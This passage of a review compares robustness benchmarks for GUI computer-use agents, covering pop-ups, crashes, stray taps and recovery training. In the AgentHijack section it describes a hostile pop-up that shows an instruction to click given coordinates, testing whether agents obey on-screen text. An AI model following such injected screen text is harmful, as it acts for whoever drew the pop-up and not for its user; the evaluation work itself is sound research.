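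The effect of unexpected screens, such as advertisements, permission requests and update prompts, varied much more between models, from a loss of about 2 points for GUI-Owl-1.5-4B to almost 30 for the 2B version. Some agents dismissed the dialog within a few steps, while others treated it as part of the task and worked through several pages of it. Delayed or ignored taps generally did the least harm, because agents tend to repeat an action that has no visible effect.

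### When "Close" is missing

Many of D-GARA's dialogs have two buttons, such as "Install Now" and "Close" on an update prompt. Agents usually choose "Close" and continue their task, which is sensible but shows little about how they would handle a longer interruption. Chen and colleagues therefore ran a test with only the more demanding option. The agent had to press "Install Now", complete the installation and then return to its task.

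Qwen2.5-VL-7B had an RSR of 96.15% when the dialogs had two buttons and 41.27% when they had only one. For AgentCPM-GUI-8B, RSR fell from 82.35% to 9.30%.

The two figures for each model come from different sets of tasks. Qwen2.5-VL's 41.27% fits 26 successes out of 63, while its 96.15% fits 25 out of 26 or an equivalent fraction such as 50 out of 52. For AgentCPM-GUI, the simplest fractions that match the figures are 14 out of 17 and 4 out of 43. The gaps are far too large to be due to chance, but the single-button tasks may also have been harder in other ways.

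The step limit could also have contributed. D-GARA's software stops a run after 15 steps by default, and installing an update uses some of them. Chen and colleagues do not say how many agents got lost during the update and how many ran out of steps.

Even so, the result makes the overall scores harder to interpret. The dialog library includes both one-button and two-button designs, so a benchmark with more "Close" buttons would make the same agent look more robust.

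It is also unclear whether the agent should press "Install Now" at all. A user who asked for a video to be liked has not agreed to a software update, and some users would want the agent to check with them first. GUI-Robust has a "human" action for this purpose. The actions listed on Chen and colleagues' project page are tapping, typing, swiping, going back, going to the home screen, waiting and declaring the task done, so an agent that considers the update the user's decision has no way to ask.

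### After a crash

Chen and colleagues describe one crash in detail. GPT-4o had to open JD.com, search for *To Live*, a novel by Yu Hua, and add the first result to the shopping cart. It entered the title in the search box, and then the framework force-stopped the app. GPT-4o recognised the crash, restarted the app and returned to the search page, but pressed the search button without re-entering the title. The box now contained a term recommended by JD.com, and the task failed.

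GPT-4o handled the crash itself correctly but then relied on its history, which still recorded the typed title, even though the current screenshot showed different text in the box. Chen and colleagues call this mistake "perception drift". They give one example and do not count how often it happened.

Liu and colleagues saw a similar problem after milder interruptions. Agents sometimes dismissed a dialog but then failed a task they had solved in the undisturbed run, either because they resumed at the wrong step or stopped too early. Liu and colleagues suggest that the interruption disrupts the agent's memory of its goal. They describe the share of such failures only as "non-trivial". Some could again be due to run-to-run randomness, since an agent that succeeds once without interruption may not succeed again.

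Giving the agent less history would not necessarily help, because agents also fail by ignoring it. In *ProBench* (2025), a Qwen model applied filters and then failed to recognise that it had done so. GUI-trained models repeatedly tapped a search box that was already active, because the screen looked almost the same before and after the first tap. After a crash, an agent needs its history to identify the intended search term, but it has to check the screen to see whether the text is still there.

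Chen and colleagues suggest that agents should learn to keep useful memories and discard misleading ones. Another option is a framework that makes the agent reassess the screen and revise its plan. One such framework, MobileRun, raised Gemini Flash 3.0's success rate from 27.5% to 67.5% in Lim and colleagues' test of recovery from mistakes. It also raised the success rate from 40.0% to 78.8% when the agent started fresh, so much of the benefit seems to come from making the agent better at phone tasks in general.

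## AgentHijack: nine disturbances applied to the same desktop tasks

AgentHijack, which Sun and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, applies nine disturbances, one at a time, to the 369 tasks in OSWorld, for a total of 3,321 disturbed tasks. The agents worked from screenshots alone and also attempted every task without a disturbance. Using the same tasks throughout allows a more direct comparison of disturbances than GUI-Perturbed and D-GARA do. GUI-Perturbed changes how a page looks, and D-GARA interrupts an agent partway through a task, but the two use different tasks and models, so their results can't show which kind of disturbance does more harm.

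### What the benchmark changes

Researchers can adjust each disturbance in a configuration file. The table gives the default settings, and its last column shows whether each disturbance changes only the picture or also the state of the computer.

| Disturbance | What the benchmark does | When | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pop-up | Draws a box asking for a click to install an extension | Every screenshot | Scene variation, as built |
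| Resolution change | Shrinks the screenshot from 1920 × 1080 to 960 × 540 | Every screenshot | Scene variation |
| Marks | Draws 50 red stars at random places | Every screenshot | Scene variation |
| Subtitle | Prints "Choose a Song to Play" along the bottom | Every screenshot | Scene variation |
| Multiple apps | Opens an unrelated program, usually a code editor | At the start | Altered starting state |
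| Accidental touch | Clicks a random button | Step 3 | Runtime anomaly |
| Minimized app | Minimizes all windows | Step 3 | Runtime anomaly |
| Network error | Blocks outside connections with a firewall | Before the start | Anomaly, present from the start |
| Verification | Locks the screen | Before the start | Anomaly, present from the start |

Sun and colleagues call the first five "visual disruptors", the next two "unexpected operations" and the last two "environment errors". The first label fits pop-ups because AgentHijack only draws them onto the screenshot. No dialog is open on the computer, so the agent can't close it, and a click on its "OK" button reaches whatever program is underneath. The agent should ignore the pop-up and continue the task.

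AgentHijack's pop-up could penalize agents for sensibly trying to close it before continuing, which is the correct response to an advertisement in GUI-Robust. Such an agent may click "OK" at every step until it runs out of steps. The pop-up also displays an instruction with coordinates, such as "Please click: (1480, 361)". Sun and colleagues adapted the design from research on hostile pop-ups, so the test partly measures whether an agent obeys text on the screen.

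The pop-up covers a quarter of the screen at its default size. It isn't clear how often it hides a button the agent needs. The paper says one setting lets the pop-up cover buttons, but in the published algorithm the same setting places it in the largest empty area.

The resolution change also affects only the image the agent sees. The real screen stays at 1920 × 1080, so a button at (900, 600) appears to the agent at (450, 300), and the agent's coordinates have to be doubled before the click. Sun and colleagues do not say whether their software does this. If it doesn't, the test measures this scaling error more than the agent's ability to read a small image.

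### Which disturbances did the most harm

Sun and colleagues tested nine models, all now well behind the best available. The table gives success rates in percent for three versions of UI-TARS and for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model from 2025.

| Condition | UI-TARS-7B-DPO | UI-TARS-72B-DPO | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | 16.20 | 22.38 | 24.21 | 8.11 |
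| Pop-up | 13.09 | 15.51 | 10.28 | 5.20 |
| Resolution change | 10.03 | 14.32 | 11.69 | 6.98 |
| Marks | 13.41 | 20.36 | 23.31 | 6.64 |
| Subtitle | 15.59 | 19.32 | 22.75 | 6.28 |
| Multiple apps | 13.85 | 18.94 | 19.25 | 2.76 |
| Accidental touch | 13.97 | 14.44 | 22.54 | 4.61 |
| Minimized app | 13.61 | 15.19 | 20.84 | 2.78 |
| Network error | 13.33 | 19.76 | 22.02 | 7.02 |
| Verification | 8.31 | 9.42 | 10.48 | 7.81 |

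Whether scene variation or runtime anomalies lower scores more depends on the model. UI-TARS-1.5-7B lost 12.5 points to the resolution change and only 1.7 to the accidental touch, while UI-TARS-72B-DPO lost about 8 points to each. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost about 1 point to the resolution change, 3.5 to the accidental touch and 5.3 to the minimized app, though it completed only about 30 tasks without disturbances.

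The ranking of the visual disturbances also differs between models. Pop-ups hurt UI-TARS-1.5-7B slightly more than the resolution change did, while UI-TARS-7B-DPO lost twice as many points to the resolution change (6.2) as to pop-ups (3.1).

Any ranking of the disturbances also depends on the settings, because one stray click and a screenshot at half size are points on different scales. Success gradually fell when Sun and colleagues shrank the screenshot further, drew more marks, or repeated the touches and minimizations.

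Many of the smaller drops could be due to chance. Sun and colleagues report no repeated runs. On Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results, the scores of two ordinary runs of UI-TARS-1.5-7B with 15 steps have a standard deviation of 1.2 points. So two undisturbed runs could easily differ by as much as this model lost to marks (0.9 points), subtitles (1.5) or the accidental touch (1.7).

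Scoring errors add some uncertainty to the measured drop in success. Qian (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, checked 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures and found that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong. In 10.7% of the runs, the scoring script had rejected a valid result, and in 4.7% the task was broken. Errors that affect the same task with and without the disturbance mostly cancel out. But an agent that takes a detour after a disturbance might reach a valid result that the script doesn't recognize, which would make the drop look too large.

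The published averages slightly understate how much the disturbances lower scores. Sun and colleagues report an average of 18.74% for UI-TARS-1.5-7B under disturbance, a net drop of 5.5 points, but they include the undisturbed score in that average. The average for the nine disturbances alone is 18.1%, a drop of 6.1 points.

### A locked screen and a missing password

The locked screen caused the largest drop for two of the three UI-TARS models and the second-largest, by a small margin, for the third. But it didn't test all the agents equally, because only the prompt for the general-purpose models gives the computer's password. The UI-TARS models could get past the lock only by guessing the password.

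Their scores of 8% to 10% may come largely from OSWorld's 30 impossible tasks, which make up 8.1% of the set. The right answer to those tasks is to report failure. An agent stuck at a lock screen might do so and earn the points without having understood the task.

The network error, by contrast, lowered scores by only one to three points in the table. Editing a spreadsheet doesn't require an internet connection, so for many tasks this disturbance probably changed nothing.

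### Misreading what happened

Sun and colleagues looked at individual runs of UI-TARS-1.5-7B to see how agents fail. When a pop-up appeared, the agent clicked it even though the button it needed was fully visible. With marks, a subtitle or a smaller screenshot, its clicks landed beside the target. When an unrelated program was open, the agent sometimes worked in the wrong window.

The accidental touch was a stray click that opened a menu while the agent was creating a Python file. The agent tried to use the menu to save the file, which it had not yet created, instead of closing the menu and returning to the file. When the benchmark minimized the windows, the agent concluded that its own last action had closed the program.

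That conclusion is understandable because the agent's history contains only screenshots and its own actions. If a window vanishes between two screenshots, the agent's last click is the only recorded event that could explain it.

When the network was down or the screen was locked, the agent kept trying actions that could not work. Sun and colleagues describe one run for each disturbance and do not count how often each mistake occurred, so the runs show how failures can happen but not which are typical.

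### GRPO across disturbed screens

Sun and colleagues also built AgentHijack-Agent, which is meant to cope better with disturbances. Its first component is UI-TARS-1.5-7B, further trained with GRPO. During this training, the model attempts each task four times, each time with a randomly chosen visual disturbance.

An attempt earns a reward of 1 if it completes the task and 0 if it fails, minus 1 if the output breaks the required format. The method then converts each reward rᵢ into a score relative to the group:

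Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the four rewards. Suppose the attempt with a subtitle succeeds and the other three (one with a pop-up, one with marks and one with a smaller screenshot) fail. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so μ is 0.25 and σ is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. The successful attempt scores (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = 1.73, and each failure scores −0.58.

Training adjusts the model to maximize

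J = (1/G) Σᵢ (1/|oᵢ|) Σⱼ min[ρᵢⱼAᵢ, clip(ρᵢⱼ, 0.8, 1.3)Aᵢ]

G is the number of attempts, here four, and |oᵢ| is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) the model wrote in attempt i. The ratio ρᵢⱼ is the updated model's probability for token j divided by the probability before the update. The clip function keeps this ratio between 0.8 and 1.3.

The formula makes the tokens of successful attempts more likely and those of failed attempts less likely, by a limited amount at a time. If an update raises the probability of a token in the successful attempt from 0.40 to 0.60, the ratio is 1.5. The formula caps the ratio at 1.3 and counts only 1.3 × 1.73, or about 2.25, so the model gains nothing from raising the probability above 0.52.

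When all four attempts fail, as often happens with hard tasks, their rewards are the same and the model has nothing to learn from comparing them. In such cases, Sun and colleagues replace one of the failures with a stored success from earlier.

Comparing attempts across different disturbances can penalize an attempt for getting a more harmful one. In the example, the attempt with the subtitle may have succeeded only because a subtitle does far less harm than a pop-up, but the attempt with the pop-up still loses points. This should roughly even out over many rounds, but each task receives only 60 attempts, four in each of 15 passes.

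A bigger problem is that Sun and colleagues took their 128 training tasks from AgentHijack itself and do not say that they left these out of the test. If these come from 128 different OSWorld tasks, the agent had practised more than a third of the set. Its success rate without any disturbance rose by 3.6 points, or about 13 tasks, which practice on the test tasks alone could explain.

### The onlooker

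The agent's second component, the "onlooker", is meant to keep the agent from treating outside events as its own mistakes. By default the onlooker is the same fine-tuned model with different prompts, and it has two jobs.

1. Before the task begins, it examines the first screenshot for known problems. If it finds one, it reports the problem and asks for a repair or a fresh start.
2. After each step, it compares the screenshots from before and after and writes a short description of what changed. These descriptions replace the actions in the agent's history.

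In principle, the second job addresses the gap in the agent's history, because an event now gets an entry regardless of who caused it. However, the prompt calls for the most significant difference "caused by the action" and suggests the form "The user click xxx, and the page xxx". If a stray click opens a menu, an onlooker that follows this prompt would tend to attribute the menu to the agent's own click.

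The starting check is also limited, because its prompt lists only two problems, a locked screen and a lost network connection. These are the two environment errors in the benchmark. The check would not help an agent facing a full disk or an expired licence.

The next table gives the success rate of the complete agent in percent and its gain over plain UI-TARS-1.5-7B in points.

| Condition | AgentHijack-Agent | Gain |
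|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | 27.80 | 3.59 |
| Pop-up | 21.51 | 11.23 |
| Resolution change | 12.53 | 0.84 |
| Marks | 27.28 | 3.97 |
| Subtitle | 26.45 | 3.70 |
| Multiple apps | 21.17 | 1.92 |
| Accidental touch | 24.37 | 1.83 |
| Minimized app | 24.51 | 3.67 |
| Network error | 23.09 | 1.07 |
| Verification | 20.15 | 9.67 |

The agent outperformed the plain model in every condition, mostly because it was already better without disturbances. Its lead was 3.6 points without disturbances and averaged 4.2 points across the nine disturbances. Its average net drop was 5.5 points, compared with 6.1 for the plain model.

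Only the gains for pop-ups and verification are clearly larger than the gain without a disturbance. The pop-up gain probably comes from training, which included pop-ups. The agent kept its advantage when Sun and colleagues changed the message in the pop-up, for instance to a gift offer. Training also included the resolution change, yet the gain there was less than a point. Training with one disturbance at a time would show more clearly what the model learns from each.

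The simpler explanation for the verification result is that the 9.7 points reflect the repair of the environment as well as the detection of the problem. In the example Sun and colleagues give, the onlooker reports the locked screen and the agent then works in a repaired environment, while the plain model had to deal with the lock screen without a password. Detecting the problem and asking for help is still useful behaviour.

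The gain was only 1.8 points for the accidental touch, about half the gain without a disturbance, even though the step-by-step descriptions should help most with that disturbance. Sun and colleagues found that a much larger onlooker model, Qwen3-VL with 235 billion parameters, brought bigger improvements. A seven-billion-parameter model may not be very good at describing changes.

### How far the scores are from current agents

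The undisturbed scores in AgentHijack are low, even for models of that period. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 4.23% of tasks, while Yutori lists it at 27.1% with a limit of 15 steps. But UI-TARS-1.5-7B scored almost the same in both sources (24.2% and 24.5%), and Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored higher in AgentHijack (11.0% compared with 4.4%).

The most likely cause of Claude's lower score is the shared prompt for general-purpose models, which asks for Python code with pixel coordinates and may not suit the way Claude gives positions. The step limit might explain part of the difference, as the AgentHijack paper gives it as 10 in one place and 15 in others. The task versions may also differ, because XLANG Lab repaired OSWorld in July 2025 and Sun and colleagues don't say which version they used. But neither would lower Claude's score so much while leaving UI-TARS's unchanged.

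The results for most general-purpose models therefore provide little evidence about robustness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's drop from 4.23% to 2.54% when the resolution changes is a difference of about six tasks. The UI-TARS results have a more believable baseline.

Current agents do far better on the undisturbed tasks. In August 2026 Yutori listed Claude Opus 5 at 83.4% and Claude Fable 5 at 86.0%, both from single runs with up to 100 steps. Intelligence-Indeed Agent, which can also act by writing code, reached 90.2%. The top score on Steel's tracker, whose entries were checked in October, was 86.1%. These figures predate the models in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), which came out in November.

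Sun and colleagues tested no agent close to this level, so their results don't show how much a stronger agent's success rate would drop. A stronger agent has more successes to lose, but it also has better grounding, and with 100 steps it has far more time to recover from a stray click.

Agents that score high on OSWorld can still make the kinds of mistakes that AgentHijack exposes. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) divided more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 subgoals and used a language model to judge whether the agent met each one. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% on this test, about eight points below its OSWorld result. Failures across models included misplaced clicks and actions irrelevant to the subgoal.

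On the longer tasks in *OSWorld2.0*, agents missed information that arrived during the task, lost track of constraints and skipped checking their work, but they rarely struggled with basic control of the screen. These failures resemble the weakness seen with accidental touches, because an agent that does not check its work is less likely to notice that someone else has closed a window.

### PrecogUI: predicting the next screen

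The onlooker describes a change after it has happened. *PrecogUI* (Kang, Ouyang and colleagues, September 2026) presents a phone agent that also tries to predict what each action will do. The agent uses Gemini 2.5 Pro for reasoning.

1. The agent compares the current layout with a memory of earlier screens. If the layout resembles a known anomaly, it uses the stored response, such as closing a pop-up.
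2. Otherwise, Gemini proposes several possible actions. For each one, a smaller model predicts the next layout as a list of element types and positions.
3. Simple rules look for trouble in the prediction. A box covering several controls suggests a pop-up, an almost empty layout suggests a blank screen, and an unchanged layout suggests that the action will have no effect.
4. The agent takes the action with the best score and looks at the result. If almost nothing has changed, it tries another way of specifying the same target. If the screen has changed in the wrong way, it goes back or, failing that, restarts the task.

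The check in step 4 measures how much the layout changed and uses Gemini to judge whether the action achieved its purpose. The prediction influences which action the agent chooses, but the agent's reaction to a surprise depends on this check, which does not compare the new screen with the prediction.

Kang and colleagues tested the agent on their benchmark, InterfereBench, which has 1,160 tasks in 34 phone apps. Each task has one clean version and two with pop-ups, notifications, blank screens, delays or sudden layout changes. The next table shows success rates in percent as the researchers added the agent's parts one by one.

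| System | Clean | Disturbed | Net drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 70.9 | 41.5 | 29.4 |
| With memory | 74.8 | 52.1 | 22.7 |
| With memory and prediction | 77.1 | 61.8 | 15.3 |
| With memory, prediction and checks | 79.2 | 68.4 | 10.8 |

Unlike AgentHijack-Agent, PrecogUI gained much more on disturbed tasks (26.9 points) than on clean ones (8.3). On the same test, UI-TARS-1.5 fell from 74.5% on clean tasks to 45.0% on disturbed ones. The agents had step-by-step instructions in these runs. When they received only the overall goal, PrecogUI fell from 52.7% to 41.6% and UI-TARS-1.5 from 36.6% to 19.2%.

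Kang and colleagues also separated training from testing more carefully, keeping the test recordings out of the training data and resetting the memory before each task. But the training and test tasks still share apps, and probably many pop-ups and blank screens. This test therefore favors an agent with a memory of known anomalies, and that advantage might shrink in an unfamiliar app.

The size of the gain from prediction is somewhat surprising, because no model can predict a randomly timed notification from the current screen. Prediction can help when an action regularly leads to an obstacle, such as an app that always opens with an advertisement, or when it helps the agent avoid a click that would do nothing. Kang and colleagues do not separate these cases.

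The timing of a disturbance also seems to matter. A single disturbance in the first five steps lowered UI-TARS's success by 3.0 points, while one after step 20 lowered it by 16.4. Only long tasks have a step 20, so task length may explain some of the difference. AgentHijack's stray click comes at step 3 by default, so its results could understate the harm of accidental touches later in a long task.

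The evidence from desktop software is weaker. Kang and colleagues did not run PrecogUI on AgentHijack. On the ordinary OSWorld tasks, it completed 20.7% within 15 steps and 27.5% within 50, similar to the UI-TARS models. They also acknowledge that predicting before every action takes extra time and computation, and the delay makes the screen more likely to change before the click.

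## AnTrap: outside interruptions compared with the agent's own errors

In AgentHijack, an agent mistook an outside event for the result of its own action. Agents also make errors of their own, such as missing a button or misreading a screen, and one screenshot may not show whether a problem came from outside or from the agent. AnTrap, an Android benchmark from August 2026, covers both. In *Are Android GUI Agents Robust Against Runtime Anomalies?*, Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took the 116 AndroidWorld tasks and added 120 in the same groups of apps. They ran all 236 tasks with and without a disturbance, which they call a trap.

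### Ten traps in four layers

The traps come from a pilot study in which three agents attempted 600 everyday tasks on physical phones. Two members of the team reviewed the recorded runs, including the successful ones, and sorted what went wrong into ten types. They grouped these types by the part of the agent's cycle they affect: the state of the screen, the agent's thinking, its action, or a "round" of several steps.

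| Layer | Trap | What the benchmark does | Average net drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | External interruption | Opens a permission request, dialog, banner or full-screen advertisement | 11 |
| State | Visual obscuration | Blurs or covers part of the screenshot | 4 |
| Thinking | Temporal conflict | Shows the model the screen from three steps earlier | 10 |
| Thinking | Visual hallucination | Changes labels in the screenshot, such as "Save" to "Delete" | 5 |
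| Action | Grounding error | Moves the tap by 20 to 50 pixels horizontally and vertically | 3 |
| Action | Type mismatch | Swaps taps, long presses and double taps, or reverses a swipe | 5 |
| Action | Intent deviation | Presses a different button or types the wrong text | 5 |
| Round | State deadlock | Ignores everything the agent does for one or more steps | 10 |
| Round | Context disruption | Presses Home or opens the list of recent apps | 12 |
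| Round | Loop | Presses Back before the agent's step, by default every second step | 9 |

The last column is an average over the 16 tested models, calculated from their published scores (14 models for grounding errors).

The thinking traps affect the model's reasoning indirectly, by showing it a false screenshot for one step. The action traps change what reaches the phone without altering the model's decision.

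Each run contains one trap. At every step in the first 80% of the step budget, the benchmark has a 16% chance of triggering the trap, and the agent gets 15% more steps to make up for the disruption. If a run ends before the trap appears, Gan and colleagues discard it and try again, up to ten times. This probably exaggerates the drop slightly, because quick successes are more likely to end before the trap appears.

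It is unclear how much the loop trap does. The description mentions repeated Back presses, but also says that the loop ends once the run has used its one allowed trap.

### What the agent's history records

A pop-up or a blurred screenshot stays in the agent's history, where the agent can look back at it. After a thinking trap, the benchmark keeps the agent's response in the history but not the false screenshot that caused it. An agent that saw "Delete" where the phone showed "Save" may later find its own remark about a "Delete" button that never existed.

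The paper describes the action traps in two different ways. According to the main text, the benchmark logs the altered action, but the more detailed appendix says it keeps the action the agent intended. An agent could find an altered action by reading its log, but if the log shows only the intended action, the agent has to notice from the next screenshot that something else happened. Its record is then wrong in much the same way as GPT-4o's record of a typed search term after the crash in D-GARA.

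### Are the tasks still solvable?

A trap that makes a task impossible cannot test robustness, so expert annotators checked whether each task in a sample was solvable without the trap, whether it was still solvable with the trap, and whether the trap could plausibly occur on a real phone. Of these tasks, 91% met all three criteria. Gan and colleagues revised the rest before including them, but do not say whether anyone checked the revised versions.

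People completed 94.1% of the tasks without a trap and 93.4% on average with one, which is good evidence that most traps leave the task solvable. That average covers only six of the ten trap types, because Gan and colleagues did not test people on the thinking traps, intent deviation or loops. A human score would have been most useful for intent deviation, because that trap can press "Confirm" when the agent meant to press "Cancel", and some actions of that kind are hard to undo.

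### Scores with and without a trap

The next table gives success rates in percent for seven of the 16 models and for people. All the models are older than the best ones available in December 2026.

| | No trap | Average with a trap | External interruption | Deadlock | Context disruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.2 | 66.5 | 64.8 | 63.1 | 63.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.9 | 63.6 | 61.9 | 63.6 | 61.4 |
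| GUI-Owl-1.5-32B-Think | 69.5 | 62.4 | 60.2 | 55.5 | 54.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.3 | 56.6 | 55.1 | 50.0 | 52.5 |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 63.1 | 47.7 | 43.2 | 42.4 | 26.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 62.7 | 56.6 | 59.3 | 54.2 | 58.9 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 29.7 | 21.8 | 28.0 | 23.7 | 13.6 |
| People | 94.1 | 93.4 | 94.1 | 93.2 | 92.8 |

Every model did worse on average with a trap. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 7.7 points, compared with 0.7 for people.

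These scores are Pass@3, the share of tasks that an agent solves in at least one of three attempts, so the drops are hard to translate into everyday reliability. Pass@3 can understate a loss on tasks the agent usually completes and overstate one on tasks it usually fails. If an agent's chance of completing a task falls from 90% to 70% per attempt, its chance of at least one success in three attempts falls only from 99.9% to 97.3%. On a harder task, a fall from 30% to 20% per attempt becomes a fall from 66% to 49%.

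Differences of two or three points mean little here. GUI-Owl-1.5-8B-Instruct scored 64.8% without a trap and 66.9% with part of the screen obscured, though obscuring the screen is unlikely to have helped it.

### Long disruptions and brief glitches

Deadlocks, context disruptions and loops lowered the models' scores by 9 to 12 points on average, while most brief glitches lowered them by 3 to 5. Gan and colleagues conclude that agents cope with immediate problems but struggle when they have to connect several steps.

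Length alone can't explain the difference, though. A context disruption is a single key press, and a single pop-up reduced the models' performance about as much as a deadlock did. The more harmful traps mostly take the agent away from the page it was working on or use up its steps. After a misplaced tap, the agent is often still on the same page and can tap again. Some misplacements may have no effect, since a tap shifted by 50 pixels can still land on a large button.

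The step budget may also explain part of the deadlock result. A deadlock lasts for up to a quarter of the original budget, with every length equally likely, but the agent gets only 15% extra steps. About two in five deadlocks therefore use more steps than the agent gains.

Individual models often do not follow the pattern. Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct lost 23 points to false labels and less than 3 to loops. GPT-5.4 Mini lost the most, almost 18 points, when part of the screen was obscured. UI-TARS-1.5-7B lost about twice as much to misplaced taps (11.9 points) as to deadlocks (6.0).

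### Does reasoning help?

Four of the models come in two versions, a "thinking" version that reasons at length before acting and an "instruct" version that only briefly describes its next action. The thinking versions scored higher without traps, but traps lowered both versions' scores by about the same amount. Qwen3-VL-8B lost 6.1 points in the thinking version and 5.8 in the instruct version, and GUI-Owl-1.5-32B lost 7.1 and 5.8. In each of the other two pairs, the two versions' losses were within 0.1 points of each other.

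The similar averages hide large differences between traps. With external interruptions, the thinking version of Qwen3-VL-8B lost 3.4 points and the instruct version lost 14.0. With loops, the thinking version lost 25.8 points and the instruct version lost 4.2. Reasoning seems to help this model handle interruptions but make it more vulnerable to loops. It's something of a coincidence that these effects nearly cancel out in the average.

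### Training against one trap at a time

Gan and colleagues then tried to reduce this weakness in GUI-Owl-7B and UI-TARS-1.5-7B through training. They used GRPO, as Sun and colleagues did for AgentHijack-Agent, with groups of eight attempts and a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The 600 training tasks were in the style of AndroidWorld but had new details, and they did not overlap with the test set. The researchers trained one version of each model without traps, ten with a single type of trap each, and one with all ten types mixed.

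The table shows GUI-Owl-7B's success rate in percent. In the last column, each row with a trap gives the result for a different model, trained on the same trap it was tested on.

| Test condition | Before training | Trained without traps | Trained on all ten | Trained on this trap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trap | 63.1 | 69.9 | 69.1 | 69.5 (average of ten models) |
| External interruption | 43.2 | 45.3 | 46.2 | 54.2 |
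| Visual obscuration | 57.6 | 58.9 | 59.7 | 66.5 |
| Temporal conflict | 40.7 | 41.9 | 42.4 | 45.8 |
| Grounding error | 59.3 | 62.7 | 62.3 | 67.4 |
| State deadlock | 42.4 | 42.8 | 43.2 | 44.9 |
| Context disruption | 26.3 | 27.5 | 27.1 | 29.2 |
| Loop | 35.6 | 36.0 | 36.0 | 36.4 |

Training without traps improved the model on ordinary tasks but barely helped when something went wrong, so the net drop from external interruptions grew from 19.9 to 24.6 points. Training with interruptions reduced the drop to about 15 points and improved results under interruption by 11 points. Part of that gain may reflect a better phone agent in general, but most of it seems to come from practice with interruptions, since training without traps improved those results by only 2.1 points.

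UI-TARS showed much the same pattern. Its success under external interruption rose from 28.0% to 29.2% after training without traps and to 36.4% after training with interruptions. With loops, it rose only from 20.8% to 21.6%.

In Gan and colleagues' tests of newer models, GUI-Owl-1.5-8B-Think, which is about the same size as GUI-Owl-7B, scored 65.3% with loops and 66.1% without a trap. A model of that size can evidently handle the loop trap, even though 600 tasks of GRPO did not teach GUI-Owl-7B to do so. This makes it doubtful that the failure to learn from deadlocks and loops is an intrinsic limitation in reasoning, as they describe it. A shortage of successful attempts to learn from doesn't explain the failure well either, because UI-TARS improved on grounding errors from a starting rate of only 17.8%.

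The largest gains also come from a favourable test, in which each specialist faced the type of trap it had trained on. Gan and colleagues don't report how the specialists did on the other nine types, or whether the test pop-ups were worded differently from those in training, a difference that mattered in SMAN-Bench. A phone user needs one agent that can handle every type of trap, but the model trained on all ten did about as well as the one trained on none. However, it had the same number of training tasks as each specialist, so it saw each type of trap far less often.

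Another limit of the action traps is that the agent doesn't make the mistake itself. Its plan and reasoning are right, but a random shift moves the tap. Trying the same thing again presumably wouldn't help an agent that had misunderstood the task. AnTrap's imitation slips mostly did less harm than its outside interruptions, but this doesn't show that real errors are the smaller problem.

### Errors that agents really made

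*Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* introduced GUI-RobustEval in May 2026. To build it, researchers at Alibaba Cloud collected about 1,500 failed desktop runs by 12 agents. Experts identified the step where each run went wrong and labeled that step with one or more of 11 error types. They also corrected any unrelated mistakes before that step.

In each of the 1,216 cases, the benchmark replays a run up to the error or to one, three or five steps past it. The agent then takes over, with the replayed steps as its history, and tries to complete the task. Another model reads the agent's first thought after the takeover and judges whether the agent has noticed the error. The table gives the results in percent, averaged over three runs.

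| Agent | Success at depth 0 | Success at depth 5 | Noticed the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 55.1 | 33.5 | 65.4 |
| Jedi-7B with GPT-5.1 | 55.8 | 29.1 | 34.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 23.4 | 11.2 | 33.9 |
| OpenCUA-32B | 45.5 | 25.9 | 50.3 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 39.6 | 23.3 | 38.0 |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 28.7 | 10.4 | 5.9 |

All of these agents lost about 40% to 65% of their successes by depth 5. The older an error is, the more work the agent has to undo, and the more of its history is based on a false assumption.

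It isn't clear what depth 0 measures. The paper describes the benchmark in one place as replaying the error itself, and in another as replaying only the correct steps before it. If depth 0 contains no error, the drop in performance from depth 0 to depth 5 reflects the full effect of the error. Otherwise, it reflects only the effect of discovering the error late. In their phone tests, Lim and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by restoring separate checkpoints before, at and after the first error.

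Noticing an error is also different from being able to repair it. GPT-5.1 noticed about a third of the errors both alone and with Jedi-7B, a separate model that finds where to click, but its success at depth 5 was more than twice as high with Jedi-7B.

Success depended heavily on the type of error. Five strong agents averaged 45% after a typing error and 43% after an action that had no effect, but only 17% after the original agent had misunderstood the task and 13% after it had worked on the wrong file, column or slide. AnTrap's action traps mostly resemble the errors that are easier to recover from.

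### Provoking failures to learn from

The same paper presents a training method, RoTS (Robustness-driven Trajectory Synthesis). It produces examples of recovery by letting agents fail and then helping them.

1. An agent attempts a task four times. The attempts form a tree that branches wherever the agent acted differently.
2. On a successful branch, the method looks for a fragile step, where the agent might easily have gone wrong, and restarts the agent there to provoke new failures.
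3. On a failed branch, another model compares the attempt with its neighbours, locates the error and writes advice. An agent then tries to recover with this advice.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for 32 rounds. Judging models remove incorrect steps, and the rest become training examples.

The method picks the step with the highest fragility score:

f = (1 − r) + c√(ln(Vₚ + 1) / (V + 1))

Here r is the share of the agent's proposed next actions that a judging model marks as correct. V is the number of times the method has already restarted from this step, Vₚ is the same count for the step before it, and c is 0.25. If the judge approves one of four proposals, the first term is 0.75. The second term shrinks as V grows, so the method doesn't return to the same weak step every time.

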